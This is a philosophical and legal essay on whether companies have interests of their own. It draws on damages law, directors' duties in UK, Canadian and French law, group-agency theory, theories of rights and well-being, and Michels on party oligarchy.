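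The reply has some support from ordinary damages law, which recognises losses that are neither financial nor emotional. The legal scholar Descheemaeker has argued that if an owner gets damages for being unable to use something during repairs, and it was not earning money, the damages must be for mental distress. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where legal academics discuss new scholarship, asks why financial loss and distress should be the only two options. Somebody can surely lose something without being poorer or upset. In an English case from 1900, for example, a ship sank a lightship belonging to the Mersey docks authority, which put a spare in its place. The House of Lords still awarded substantial damages for the loss of use, although the authority could not be distressed and, the shipowners had argued, was not out of pocket.

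For businesses, though, Serghides's list raises the same doubt as the one in *Comingersoll*, since commercial credibility and organisational stability matter to a company mostly because they help it make money. Serghides also describes companies' protection under the Convention as functional and insists that the Convention exists for human beings. An injury to a "legally protected interest" can simply be an injury to something the law has decided to protect, as a formalist would readily accept.

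The reply is much stronger for bodies that do not trade. Suppose a dispute ties up the lighthouse foundation's money for seventeen years, after which the court returns all of it with full interest. The foundation is no poorer, it has no members, and its board members were not distressed. But the lighthouse, which the foundation existed only to keep in repair, has fallen into ruin. A defender of the derivative view can say that visitors and sailors lost something. If ships now navigate by satellite and nobody visits that stretch of coast, the defender must say that the delay harmed no one. A supporter of the own-interest view can say that it harmed the foundation, provided that the failure of an aim can be bad for something that will never know of the failure.

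## What company law means by the interests of the company

Company law seems to support the own-interest view better than damages do. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, directors owe a duty of loyalty to the company rather than to its shareholders. If directors must act for the good of the company, it is natural to think that the company has a good of its own.

A person can owe a duty to one party that concerns the good of another. A nanny, for example, owes the parents who hire her a contractual duty to look after their child. The parents can sue her or release her from the job, but she has to consider what is good for the child. Similarly, directors owe their duty to the company, so the company can enforce or waive it, but this leaves open whose good the directors have to promote.

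### A sale that came too late

*Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), a decision of the UK Supreme Court, shows the difference. Francesco Costa chaired Spring Media, a holding company. The company and its investors had agreed to work towards selling the business by the end of 2019. The board left the sale to Costa, who thought waiting would bring a much better price. He told the company's advisers something different from what the board had agreed, misled the other directors about this and rebuffed their questions. Then the pandemic destroyed any prospect of a good sale. The trial judge found that Costa had sincerely believed he was acting in the company's interests, and summed up his attitude as "they will thank me in the long run".

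The Supreme Court held that Costa had breached his duty. Judges do not second-guess a director's honest view of what is best for the company, but his duty of good faith also covers how he pursues it. Lord Briggs called the other directors "the human manifestation of the Company", so by hiding his plan from them Costa had hidden it from the company. The company's view of the sale was whatever its board had decided, through attribution of the kind applied to the cashier's knowledge in the Tesco case.

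Costa was supposed to promote the company's success, and the agreement allowed for a sale of all the shares. In such a sale the buyer pays the investors, and the company itself gets only a new owner. Lord Briggs nevertheless inferred that the board had seen the sale as the best way to promote the company's success. This inference makes sense only if that success meant a good return for its investors.

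Section 172 of the Act supports this reading. Directors must aim at the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", and the section does not mention any benefit to the company apart from its members. Directors must also have regard to long-term consequences, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, among other things. The government's explanatory notes to the Act call this principle "enlightened shareholder value". A board may keep a struggling factory open because closing it would ruin the firm's reputation and cost the shareholders more later, but keeping it open purely for the workers' sake is much harder to justify.

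### Canada, Delaware and France

Delaware, the American state where many large companies incorporate, most clearly puts shareholders first when a company is for sale. Directors must then get the best value they can for the shareholders, a rule called the Revlon duty after a case involving the cosmetics firm.

The Canadian telecommunications company BCE relied on this duty when it became the target of a bidding war. All three offers involved more debt, which threatened the credit rating of bonds held by earlier lenders, known as debentureholders. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, BCE argued that its directors had to maximise value for shareholders, and the debentureholders replied that Canadian law required the directors to serve the corporation at all times.

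In *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted the debentureholders' account of directors' duty but ruled against them. Mondaq's *Do Not Ask for Whom the Bell Tolls* quotes the judges as saying that when the interests of shareholders or others conflict with the corporation's, "the directors' duty is clear" and is owed to the corporation. The law firm Osler explains in *Key Lessons from the BCE Decision* (2008) that directors may consider employees, creditors, consumers, governments and the environment, but need not. York University's *BCE Inc v 1976 Debentureholders* (2008) reports that the debentureholders lost because they could have negotiated protection in their contracts and because courts defer to directors' business judgment.

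Of these common-law rules, the Canadian one sounds most like the own-interest view, but in practice its phrase "best interests of the corporation" freed directors from the demands of any single group. The judges in the BCE case accepted that serving the corporation would benefit some groups and hurt others, and left the choice to the directors. If BCE had interests of its own, we would expect the judges to have decided the case on whether the extra debt was good for BCE.

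French law goes further in its wording. Article 1833 of the Civil Code had long required companies to be formed in the common interest of their members. A 2019 statute, the PACTE law, added that a company shall be managed in its *intérêt social*, or corporate interest, taking social and environmental issues into account (Pietrancosta 2019, *"Intérêt social" and "raison d'être"*). The article therefore applies the members' interest to the company's formation and the company's own interest to its management. In *Amendement No 183*, Descoeur, Straumann and colleagues proposed adding "and in that of its members" to the new rule, but nobody moved the amendment in the debate.

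Buchberger (2021) notes that Léon Michoud, a French defender of the real-entity theory, held that a company's interest comes before its legal personality, because the interest reveals that there is a person to recognise. The 2019 law doesn't commit France to this view. Legislators took the phrase *intérêt social* (corporate interest) from earlier court decisions and, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard points out in *Loi PACTE*, did not define it. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, aimed to stop judges from annulling a company's decisions merely because they went against the *intérêt social*. Its sponsors did not want judges too involved in running companies. The standard can guide managers, but because Parliament left it undefined and some legislators wanted to limit judges' use of it, it is weak evidence that French law has found an interest beyond those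 of the people involved.

### Whose money is at risk

The meaning of the phrase is clearest when a company is running out of money. In May 2009 the directors of a British company, AWA, paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA could pay its debts, but it was liable for cleaning up pollution in the Fox River in Wisconsin, at an uncertain cost. The bill was far larger than the directors had estimated, and AWA went into insolvent administration in October 2018. BTI, a company that had acquired AWA's legal claims, sued the directors for failing to consider the creditors.

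The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022) because insolvency was neither imminent nor probable when the directors paid the dividend. But the judges confirmed that directors' duty changes as a company approaches insolvency, when the company's interests are "taken to include" those of its creditors as a whole. The worse the company's finances, the more weight the creditors' interests carry. Once an insolvent liquidation is inevitable, the shareholders' interests carry no weight.

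The rule came to England from Australia through the case of Mr Dodd, a director of two insolvent companies. Shortly before both went into liquidation, he moved £4,000 from one of them, West Mercia Safetywear, to its parent. The Court of Appeal held him liable. As Phillips, Arnold and Kok recount in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*, the court adopted an Australian judge's reasoning that the shareholders of a solvent company are entitled to be regarded as the company when questions of directors' duties arise. When a company is insolvent, its assets belong "in a practical sense" to the creditors, who will get whatever the liquidator can raise. In *Sequana*, Lord Hodge justified the change on the ground that the creditors' stake grows relative to the shareholders', borrowing Lord Briggs's phrase "skin in the game".

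The judges treated a company's interests as equivalent to its shareholders' in good times and to its creditors' once liquidation was inevitable, and gave no weight to any other interests the company might have. By contrast, if a man called Ali goes bankrupt, his creditors can take his savings, but nobody would say that his interests now include theirs. His health and friendships are still good for him. The judges' approach strongly suggests that "the interests of the company" means the interests of whoever will bear its losses.

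The law seems to track financial stakes only roughly, and it doesn't require directors to consider the creditors' share of the risk until the danger is close. Employees may lose more than anyone when a firm collapses, yet apart from any wages it owes them, they count only as one of the factors in section 172. The people with claims over the Fox River already bore a real risk in 2009, but AWA's directors had no duty to consider them. AWA's main creditor did win a separate claim under a statute against transfers meant to defeat creditors, but Griffin and Purnell (2022), in a note on the judgment, add that Sequana was by then insolvent and repaid none of the dividend.

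Lord Briggs also gave a reason that doesn't depend on stakes, which is that the company owes its creditors money. An insolvent company has responsibilities to its creditors, an idea he traced to Roman law, and the directors, as "custodians of the conscience of the company", must see that it meets them. This is closer to how we think about Ali, but it requires only that the company have duties, and Smith and Co had duties without having any interests.

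### A gamble on new tiles

Suppose the roof-tile company has assets worth 100 and debts of 95. If it closed today, its creditors would get 95 and its shareholders 5. The directors could instead put everything into a new kind of solar tile, which is equally likely to leave the assets worth 150 or 60. Limited liability means the shareholders can't lose more than their 5.

| | No gamble | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average if they gamble |
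|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 5 | 55 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Creditors | 95 | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 60 | 105 |

The shareholders favour the gamble because they get all the gains and the creditors suffer nearly all the losses. They would favour it even if success raised the assets only to 130. The assets would then be worth 95 on average, so the gamble would destroy value, but the shareholders' average would still be 17.5.

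If "the company's interest" means the shareholders' interest, the directors should take the gamble, and if it means the creditors' interest, they should refuse it. English law doesn't give a firm answer. On Lord Briggs's test, directors must consider creditors when they know or ought to know that insolvency is imminent or that an insolvent liquidation is probable. An even chance of disaster falls just short of probable, although a judge might think that a cushion of 5 already puts the company on the border of insolvency. Lord Reed and Lady Arden would also apply the rule when the planned transaction would put the company in that position. If the chance of failure were 60 per cent, the directors would probably have to weigh the creditors' interests, although the creditors' average loss would have risen only from 17.5 to 21.

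If the company has an interest of its own, distinct from those of its shareholders and creditors, we need to know what it is. It might be an interest in having more assets, in which case the company should gamble, since 105 is more than 100. But the shareholders and creditors divide those assets between them, so this interest is just the sum of theirs. It might instead be an interest in survival, which does differ from what either group wants. The company should then refuse the gamble, because failure would probably finish it. But the directors would also have to turn down a buyer who offered 130 for all the assets so that the company could close, even though the sale would pay the creditors in full and leave 35 for the shareholders. Few people apart from the managers, whose jobs depend on the company, would regret that sale.

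The financing matters too. If the company had no debts, the shareholders would bear every loss themselves. With the same kiln, staff and solar tiles, the gamble would still be worth 105 on average, and a board might reasonably take it. A supporter of the own-interest view can rightly say that debt threatens a company's survival and so changes what is good for it. But that commits the supporter to treating survival as the company's interest, which leads to the awkward result in the case of the buyer's offer.

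### A long-term interest in the enterprise

There is a case for the opposite reading. Shareholders can sell their shares at any time and creditors only want to be repaid, but the enterprise may last for a century, so perhaps the law has to protect the enterprise itself. On this reading, the Canadian judges meant what they wrote, and the directors in *Sequana* still owed their duty to the company because they had to look after the company itself.

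Some rules seem to favour this reading. English courts once let shareholders see their company's confidential legal advice, but the Privy Council abolished this right in a dispute involving the company Jardine Strategic. According to the New Law Journal, the court's reason was that companies are separate entities and do not act as trustees for their shareholders. If a company's interests were just its shareholders' interests, it would be odd to keep its legal advice from them.

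English law also has a version of the *Barcelona Traction* rule, barring shareholders from suing when their shares lose value merely because the company has lost money. In *Marex*, the Supreme Court allowed a creditor who held no shares to sue (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020). Lord Reed regarded the bar as a rule of company law specific to companies and their shareholders, whereas the minority saw only general rules about damages. On Lord Reed's view, shareholders must leave the claim to the company even when they clearly bear the loss.

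However, the interests of people can explain both rules. A company that had to show its legal advice to a shareholder who was suing it would struggle to get candid advice, and the other shareholders would suffer. If every shareholder could sue over the same loss, the wrongdoer might have to pay twice, or the first to sue might take money that the company needed for its creditors. These are reasons to put a single body in control of claims and information, but that body need not have interests of its own, just as parents can control a nanny's contract although their child is the one who needs looking after.

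The rules on consent offer a better test, because the two readings imply different rules. If directors must protect the enterprise for its own sake, the shareholders' consent should not excuse harming it, just as parents cannot excuse a nanny who neglects their child. In English law, shareholders can generally authorise or ratify a breach of the directors' duty. Phillips and colleagues explain that shareholders lose this power when the company is actually insolvent, and the judges in *Sequana* left open how much earlier it ends. So consent stops excusing directors at around the point where the creditors' money is at stake. While the company is solvent, nobody can object on behalf of the enterprise. A woman who owns every share in a thriving hundred-year-old firm can close it because she is bored, and as long as it pays its debts, its directors wrong no one in company law by helping her.

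Someone who believes that firms have interests of their own could reply that the law does not protect every interest. For centuries farmers could do more or less what they liked to their animals, even though the animals had interests. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it can no longer use directors' duties as evidence that firms have interests. Their case would then depend on whether a group agent, an organisation with stable aims and judgments of its own, can be better or worse off at all.

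## Whether aims without feelings amount to interests

A board of directors can adopt a view that most of its members reject, even if no one cheats or makes a mistake. Suppose three directors run the roof-tile company. They agree that it should buy a new kiln if orders will grow and the kiln will cut fuel costs, and otherwise not. Anna believes both conditions will be met. Boris expects orders to grow but doubts that the kiln will cut fuel costs. Carla expects the kiln to cut fuel costs but thinks orders will stay flat.

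| | Will orders grow? | Will the kiln cut fuel costs? | Should the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, a board that settles every question by majority vote would contradict itself. It would hold that orders will grow, that the kiln will cut costs, that these two things are enough to justify buying it, and that the company should not buy it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

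The directors could vote only on the purchase and turn it down, but then they would have no reason to give the kiln salesman, since a majority thinks that orders will grow and a majority thinks that the kiln will save fuel. Or they could vote on those two premises and accept whatever follows, in which case the company buys the kiln although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If there were a third condition, that the bank will lend on decent terms, and only Anna, the one director who favoured the purchase, doubted it, each condition would pass by two votes to one. The company would then buy a kiln that all three directors think it should not buy.

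In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered methods that work for any consistent opinions the members might have, give every member's opinion equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule, based only on members' opinions about that question. On connected questions like those about the kiln, no such method can guarantee that the group's answers are complete and consistent. A board that needs consistent policies therefore has to give something up, usually by letting some of its answers follow from earlier ones. If the directors accepted the sales forecast in January and the engineer's report on fuel in March, they are more or less committed to buying the kiln by May, whatever they think of it by then.

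### From procedures to agents

Peter French, an American philosopher, had already argued in 1979 that companies act on intentions of their own. They do so through what he called a corporate internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart that determines who may decide what and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's. When a manager signs an order for a kiln within this structure, her act is also the company's act, and the company's reasons for it may differ from hers, for example if she signed because she wanted to go home. English judges similarly attributed a cashier's knowledge to Tesco, but they were deciding how a statute should apply, whereas French meant to describe what companies are.

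List and Pettit developed the idea in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent, in their sense, has some picture of its surroundings and some goals, and it acts on that picture to achieve the goals. Their introductory example is a small robot that rolls around a tabletop setting cylinders upright. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, distinguishes two tests that such an agent can pass. The first is whether it has mechanisms that tend to make its beliefs and desires fit together. The second is whether an observer can explain and predict what it does by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The roof-tile company passes both. Its procedures keep its judgments consistent with each other, and the company's view of the kiln explains why it bought the kiln better than any director's view does. Pettit (2023) has since listed five elements of group agency, including members who go along with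 the arrangement, somebody with authority to speak for the group, and a capacity to make commitments.

One objection is that directors can vote strategically. Boris, who doesn't want the kiln, could vote that orders will stay flat whatever he believes. The board's "judgment" about orders would then reflect his tactics, and we would understand the company better by studying Boris. Another objection is that the board's conclusion follows entirely from the directors' votes and the rule for combining them. List and Pettit can accept this, because they need only the weaker claim that we can't work out what the company thinks about the kiln from what its directors think about the kiln. The objection about Boris is more serious, but a supplier who has to predict whether the company will honour an order can usually ignore boardroom tactics and rely on the company's policies.

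We can reasonably call some companies agents, in a fairly thin sense. Mary Inc., the vet's one-woman firm, hardly qualifies, since its views are just Mary's. The discursive dilemma concerns only what a company judges and does, so it leaves open whether anything is good or bad for the company.

### Agents that don't matter for their own sake

List and Pettit think that group agents do not matter for their own sake. They hold that something is good only if it is good for human beings or, more generally, for beings with feelings. According to Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, their main practical conclusion is that we ought to give group agents legal rights and responsibilities, but more limited rights than individuals have. Their position combines a strong claim about what groups are with a version of the derivative view about why they matter.

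They say little to defend the second half. In an endnote that Collins quotes, they take it "as a working assumption" that group agents lack whatever makes individual human beings valuable, such as the right kind of sentience. In the main text they add that individuals create and organise group agents, and that the case for or against equal rights should be made in the reasoning of individuals. Collins replies that parents create and organise their children, yet nobody would leave children's rights to be settled by parents reasoning among themselves. The obvious difference between a child and a company is that the child can suffer, but that answer relies on the assumption in the endnote.

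Kendy Hess, who also believes in corporate agents, thinks that property rights, a voice in decisions and bodily integrity matter because people are vulnerable to hunger, humiliation and hatred. A company can want resources and weigh means and ends from its own rational point of view, but it feels nothing, so it can't go hungry without those resources.

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, argues against List and Pettit's treatment of human beings as natural persons and groups as something added later. Rovane thinks that the rational unity of any agent, including a single human being, is never given but is a product of effort and will. If that is right, a well-run company and a well-organised human life are achievements of the same kind. But even if a person has to work to become a single rational agent, she doesn't have to work to feel toothache, and List and Pettit can base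 the priority of human beings on that.

On Adina Preda's version of the will theory, a group with a coherent decision procedure can make choices that don't reduce to its members' choices, and so it meets the conceptual requirements for holding a right. She adds that such a group may still have no moral rights. It makes sense to ask whether a company has a moral right to speak, as it would not for a sip of coffee, but the answer may be no. Rafanelli (2017) argues in *A Defense of Individualism in the Age of Corporate Rights* that even if companies are agents, their moral rights derive from their members' rights and are therefore more limited.

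### What Raz says about artificial persons

Joseph Raz, the leading interest theorist, seems to allow companies to have rights. On his account, a being can have rights if its well-being is of ultimate value, meaning that its value does not derive from what it contributes to something else. It can also have rights if it is an "artificial person", such as a corporation. So a company, unlike an animal, can qualify whether or not its well-being has any value.

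Raz offers one reason for this, which Sepinwall (2015) quotes in a note in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*. He thinks that little needs saying, because whatever accounts for the existence of artificial persons "also accounts for their capacity to have rights". This is trivially true of legal rights, since creating a company creates something that can hold them, much as creating a bank account creates something that can hold a balance. But the reason doesn't work for moral rights. A registrar can bring a company into legal existence, but that doesn't make it true that people wrong the company by breaking a promise to it. Raz's clause looks much more like a stipulation than the conclusion of an argument, and Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, remark that he thinks organisations can make moral claims but says little about why.

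It also fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory. Being on the list of possible right-holders does not give a company any particular right, because Raz's definition still requires the company's well-being to be reason enough to put somebody else under a duty. His best defence is probably to compare the company to a journalist, whose right to protect sources rests mostly on the public's interest. A company might likewise have a slight good of its own, which gains weight because protecting it serves people. On this reading the company does have interests, but they would never justify a duty unless other people's interests also supported it.

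Joel Feinberg, another interest theorist, would not count companies as holders of rights at all. According to Sepinwall, he held that an interest can ground a right only if it deserves protection for its holder's own sake. To have such interests, a being needs consciousness, wants and strivings, and a natural direction of growth. A company's interests cannot ground rights if we protect them only for its members' sake.

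### Mill and the interest in security

Wright draws on John Stuart Mill to reach the same conclusion as Feinberg. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued that violations of rights provoke fiercer indignation than other wrongs because rights protect our interest in security, which he thought the most vital of all interests. Because everyone depends on being safe from everyone else, Mill thought, we feel threats to security so intensely that the feeling becomes different in kind and includes an animal desire to retaliate. Wright argues that a company, considered as an entity distinct from its members, feels neither outrage nor pain when somebody restricts or dissolves it, so it lacks the special interest in security that justifies moral rights such as freedom of speech.

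A critic could argue that an interest in security does not depend on the feeling that accompanies it. According to Mill, the thirst for retaliation gets its moral justification from the importance of what is at stake. The feeling is a sign that security matters, but does not make it matter. Companies plainly depend on security too, since the roof-tile company could not plan anything if its competitors were free to burn down the factory. Wright therefore needs the further premise that security is good only for beings who can be happy or unhappy. Mill would accept this premise because he identified happiness with pleasure and the absence of pain. Someone who rejects that view of happiness has no reason yet to accept Wright's conclusion.

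Wright has a separate argument for will theorists, again based on Kant's innate right to freedom. Exercising that right takes bodily powers, because we must use our bodies to achieve any aim. A company has no body, and although its members do, they could always refuse to carry out its decisions. This argument seems too strong, because a paralysed woman also depends on other people to carry out many of her decisions, and any of them could refuse, but she has as much right to freedom as they do. Wright could answer that she has lost the use of powers that were hers, whereas a company never had any.

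### Blame, punishment and the vote

Denying companies any standing is harder if we want to blame them. List and Pettit think we should blame them, partly because a company can do serious wrong even when nobody in it did much wrong. If we could blame only individuals, such cases would leave a "deficit" of responsibility. Pettit had argued earlier that companies qualify as responsible because they have autonomy, normative judgment and the capacity for self-control.

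In *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, Hasnas turns this into a paradox. Most liberal theories of democracy hold that everyone subject to the law is entitled to vote, and anyone with Pettit's three capacities is subject to the law. So if companies have those capacities, they should have the vote. Hasnas argues that Pettit's own case for corporate autonomy undermines the strongest objection to corporate voting, which is that shareholders or directors would vote twice. The company that bought the unwanted kiln, for example, was not expressing any director's opinion, so its vote would not be a second vote for any of them.

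A better objection, which Sepinwall reports from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, is that a person can set up several companies "at the drop of a hat". A landlord with forty flats could register forty companies before polling day. This is a strong reason to deny companies the vote, but it concerns the effect on other voters, not whether companies would have a stake in the result, and it would apply equally if companies had feelings.

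Sepinwall examines a compromise that goes back to Donaldson's work around 1980. On this view, companies are moral agents, so we can hold them responsible, but they are not moral persons, so they lack many of the rights that people have. She argues that this strategy fails under both the will theory and the interest theory of rights. H. L. A. Hart's version of the will theory makes moral agency sufficient for certain general rights, so any company we may blame has them. Among interest theorists, Raz holds that companies can have rights. Feinberg denies this, but Sepinwall points out that his main reason, their lack of consciousness, also disqualifies them from moral agency. She concludes that the question of a company's moral status is a distraction, and looks for another way to punish companies while denying them rights.

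Hasnas would rather give up corporate blame. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that holding companies morally responsible achieves nothing desirable that we couldn't achieve in other ways, and that it conflicts with basic liberal values. A regulator who wants the tile company to stop poisoning a stream can fine it until poisoning is no longer profitable, without deciding whether it is guilty or sorry. But many people who read about a deadly industrial accident are angry with the firm as well as its managers, and Hasnas has to say that their anger at the firm is misplaced.

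Lovett and Riedener consider whether agency could give companies some moral claims and not others. We seem to owe it to a university to keep a contract with it, and to owe gratitude to an orphanage that raised us. But we would find it absurd if Goldman Sachs asked for the vote, or if Standard Oil had claimed a right to life when the government broke it up in 1911. One could suggest that promises and gratitude depend on agency, while the vote and the right to life depend on welfare, which companies lack. Lovett and Riedener reject this as ad hoc, because killing an agent impairs its agency at least as much as breaking a promise to it does.

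Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes two partly overlapping systems of obligation. A morality of humanity requires us to promote the welfare of people and animals. A morality of respect limits how we may treat rational agents, even foolish ones, because they have authority to direct their own lives. Many animals are owed only the first kind of obligation, while a company might conceivably be owed only the second. We could then wrong the company without making it worse off.

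But this would not save the compromise, because few things override an agent's authority more completely than forcing it to dissolve. It is also doubtful that a company has such authority. The woman who closed her thriving hundred-year-old firm out of boredom did not override anyone's authority, because the decision was legally hers. When we defer to a company's choices, we are normally deferring to the people entitled to make them.

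### Whether a company could feel something after all

Even if interests require feelings, someone who accepts that companies have beliefs and desires may find it hard to deny that they have feelings too. Many defenders of corporate agency explain corporate belief through functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. Companies also have states that work rather like pain. After a disastrous venture in Spain, a company might withdraw, shed the division and avoid the Spanish market for years. If playing the role is enough for belief, why isn't it enough for pain? Collins cites the philosopher Silver as a recent exception to the consensus that groups are not moral patients. Silver argues that we are badly placed to judge whether companies are conscious, since we are such different creatures.

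Collins reports that Eric Schwitzgebel thinks a country like the United States could be conscious under integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how far a system unifies its information. List replied that such groups are not integrated enough, and Collins agrees.

Defenders of corporate agency can reasonably define beliefs by their role without defining pain the same way. Beliefs matter to an account of agency because of what they make an agent do, but pain matters morally because of what it is like to have it. A company's withdrawal from Spain doesn't establish that the company feels anything, just as a thermostat's response to heat doesn't establish that the thermostat does. Our ignorance about whether a company can suffer isn't enough reason to treat it as if it could, because its claims would then compete with people's. *Group rights and shared interests*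 raises the same worry about groups in general, that if they are objects of moral concern in their own right, their interests might override their members'.

Collins's more original argument starts from blame. List and Pettit say that an agent is fit for blame if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and has control over which it takes. A complex machine could meet all three conditions, but it would be odd to resent it. Collins thinks the missing condition is the capacity to feel remorse. A company would lack this too if it had only its procedures, but she argues that a company can feel remorse through its members. A member's feeling belongs to the group when she has it within her role, because of the role, while performing it, and while adopting the group's point of view.

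Collins gives the example of a university that falls in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately does not care about rankings may still feel humiliated at work, because the university's culture requires her to care. Collins argues that this humiliation is not bad for the lecturer as a private person, since she does not share the attitude behind it. On Collins's view, the humiliation belongs to the university, which can have a right against public scorn that does not rest on anyone else's interests. Hunger, by contrast, belongs only to the person who feels it, since jobs rarely require people to be hungry. The resulting range of group rights is small and depends on how human beings feel and act.

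Collins's argument might appeal to the Strasbourg judges who counted the managers' anxiety towards Comingersoll's compensation, since it explains how such anxiety could be the company's own. But even if the lecturer feels humiliated only because of her job, she is the one who feels it, and that alone gives us reason to spare her. Collins accepts that there is only one feeling and one subject of experience, so once we have counted the lecturer's distress, it is unclear what counting the university as a second victim adds. Collins answers that the right rests on the whole emotion, including the university's concern for its rankings, and that this concern was never the lecturer's. But people don't ordinarily think that concern for rankings deserves protection for its own sake.

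### One company, forced to dissolve

The disagreement about interests is largely a disagreement about well-being. Suppose a ministry orders the roof-tile company to dissolve because it has decided that the country has too many tile makers. The ministry pays off the company's debts and gives the three shareholders the full value of their shares. The staff move to equally good jobs, and customers buy equally good tiles elsewhere. Different theories of well-being can give different answers about whether anything bad has happened to the company.

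On hedonism, the best-known experience-based account, only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse. A company feels neither, so on this account nothing can be bad for it. One well-known problem for hedonism is that a man whose friends secretly despise him seems worse off than one whose friends are sincere, even if he never finds out. Those who think companies have interests of their own may hope this example helps their case, since it suggests that a harm need not be felt.

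An account of well-being can allow harms that nobody feels while denying that something without any feelings can be harmed. Lovett and Riedener describe one on which friendships, knowledge and projects all make a life better, but only if the person endorses having them, and endorsing something involves feeling positively towards it. On this account, a man who endorsed having a real friendship but was deceived by a false friend is worse off, even if he never feels it. A company has no feelings, so it endorses nothing in this sense.

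Some people will still think the ministry destroyed something money did not replace. Lovett and Riedener can explain this without supposing the company was a victim. They argue that people have an interest in taking part in successful group agency, in doing something difficult well with others, provided they take part willingly. Anna may have spent thirty years building the company with Boris and Carla, and an equally well-paid job elsewhere would not give that back. The same interest explains why we should keep promises to Oxford University even if everyone who negotiated them has left, because breaking them would spoil something its present members are trying to do together.

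This makes the derivative view much stronger. In the story of the seized factory, a defender of that view had little to object to once the government had paid the shareholders. Now she can object that Anna, Boris and Carla have lost a shared enterprise. But if nobody had cared about the company, and its shares had just passed from one fund to another, she would again have little to object to.

Desire-based accounts are the most promising for the own-interest view. On the simplest version, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If companies have desires, as List and Pettit believe, it seems that things can go well or badly for them. Whether dissolution is bad for this company then depends on what it wanted. If its sole aim was to earn money for its shareholders, and the ministry paid them everything the company was worth, the order achieved that aim early. If its aim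 was to go on making tiles in the valley where it started, the order defeated it. So two companies with identical factories, staff and histories could fare differently under the same order because their articles of association differed by one sentence, and the directors could remove the harm by deleting that sentence before the order was made.

People also sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, but we often suspect that a prisoner who has talked herself out of wanting freedom is still badly off. It is hard to suspect the same of a company that has amended its articles. The tabletop robot is also a problem for desire theories. It has a goal in List and Pettit's sense, so switching it off while a cylinder lies on its side would frustrate a desire. Few desire theorists want to say that this is bad for the robot. They could require desires to involve some felt attraction, but that would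 exclude the company too. They could require more complexity, which might let the company in, but they would then have to explain why complexity makes achieving a goal good for the agent that has it.

Lovett and Riedener object that a desire-based account implies too much. If frustrating a company's desires harms it, they argue, then Goldman Sachs has a claim to vote, Standard Oil had a claim to life, and organisations will have all the claims that people have. This doesn't follow on their own interest theory, under which a being has a claim only if its interest is much weightier than the opposing interests of others. A company could have a weak interest in survival that is easily outweighed by the interests of motorists paying monopoly prices. Someone can therefore accept that companies have interests and still support breaking up Standard Oil.

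Goal-based accounts of interests do not require wants. Some environmental philosophers, such as Paul Taylor, hold that anything with an end of its own has a good that deserves some respect, including a plant that grows towards the light. On this view dissolution was bad for the tile company, since it can no longer pursue any end. Lovett and Riedener accept that Goldman Sachs has interests in the sense in which a plant has an interest in good lighting, but deny that this sense matters morally. A plant may even have a stronger claim to interests than the tile company, because it would grow towards the light if there were no people, whereas the company's ends, like a kettle's, were given to it by people.

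On Raz's own account of well-being, a person's life goes well largely through success in worthwhile pursuits that she has willingly adopted. The company was succeeding at making good roof tiles, which is worthwhile because people need dry houses. But its customers are now buying equally good tiles from somebody else. If the worth of the pursuit lies in what it does for people, the ministry's order has done very little harm overall, and it is hard to find a separate loss to the company.

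A goal-based account also has to identify the company's goal. Donaldson found this a problem for anyone who derives a company's rights from its purpose, because even the shareholders may want several things from it, such as profit, fair wages and support for a political cause, and the list could go on indefinitely. He therefore stopped assuming that all firms share one purpose and asked what each kind of firm is for. That works if a firm's activities match its purpose. But suppose a company's articles say that it makes roof tiles, while its managers have spent the last fifteen years buying and selling land. Closing the kiln may be bad for the company if its goal is the one in its articles, and good for it if its goal is the one its managers pursue.

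## Organisations that outlive or abandon their purpose

The tile company whose managers took up land dealing is invented, but sociologists have described many real organisations that ended up doing something their founders never intended. They call it goal displacement when an organisation's survival or procedures replace its original purpose.

Supporters of the own-interest view can argue from organisations that outlive their purpose. Suppose a charity exists to defeat a disease, and it carries on after a vaccine wipes the disease out. Neither the founders' purpose nor the patients' needs can explain this, because the purpose has been achieved and there are no more patients. A supporter could conclude that the charity has come to aim at its own survival, and that anything which strives to exist has a stake in existing. The second step is open to doubt, because an aim without feelings may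 not make anything good for its holder. But whether organisations aim at their own survival is at least partly a factual question.

### Paid officials in a workers' party

The classic account comes from Robert Michels, a sociologist who belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). It was the first socialist party with a million members. A party of that size can't settle its business in meetings, so the members elect delegates. According to *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of Michels's book *Political Parties*, the delegates at first keep their ordinary jobs and receive at most a small temporary grant. As the work comes to require legal knowledge, skilled public speaking and negotiation with employers, the party starts paying people to do it full time. These officials learn things that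 other members don't have time for, which makes them hard to replace. After some years they regard the post as their own property.

Party officials also have a lot to lose. The party ran a school in Berlin for future officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual work. Michels noted that students who didn't get a post tended to resent the party. A former manual worker who now has an office job in the party has good reason to avoid any strike or uprising that might destroy it. Michels thought that the normal growth of an organisation leaves "an indelible stamp of conservatism" on even the most revolutionary party.

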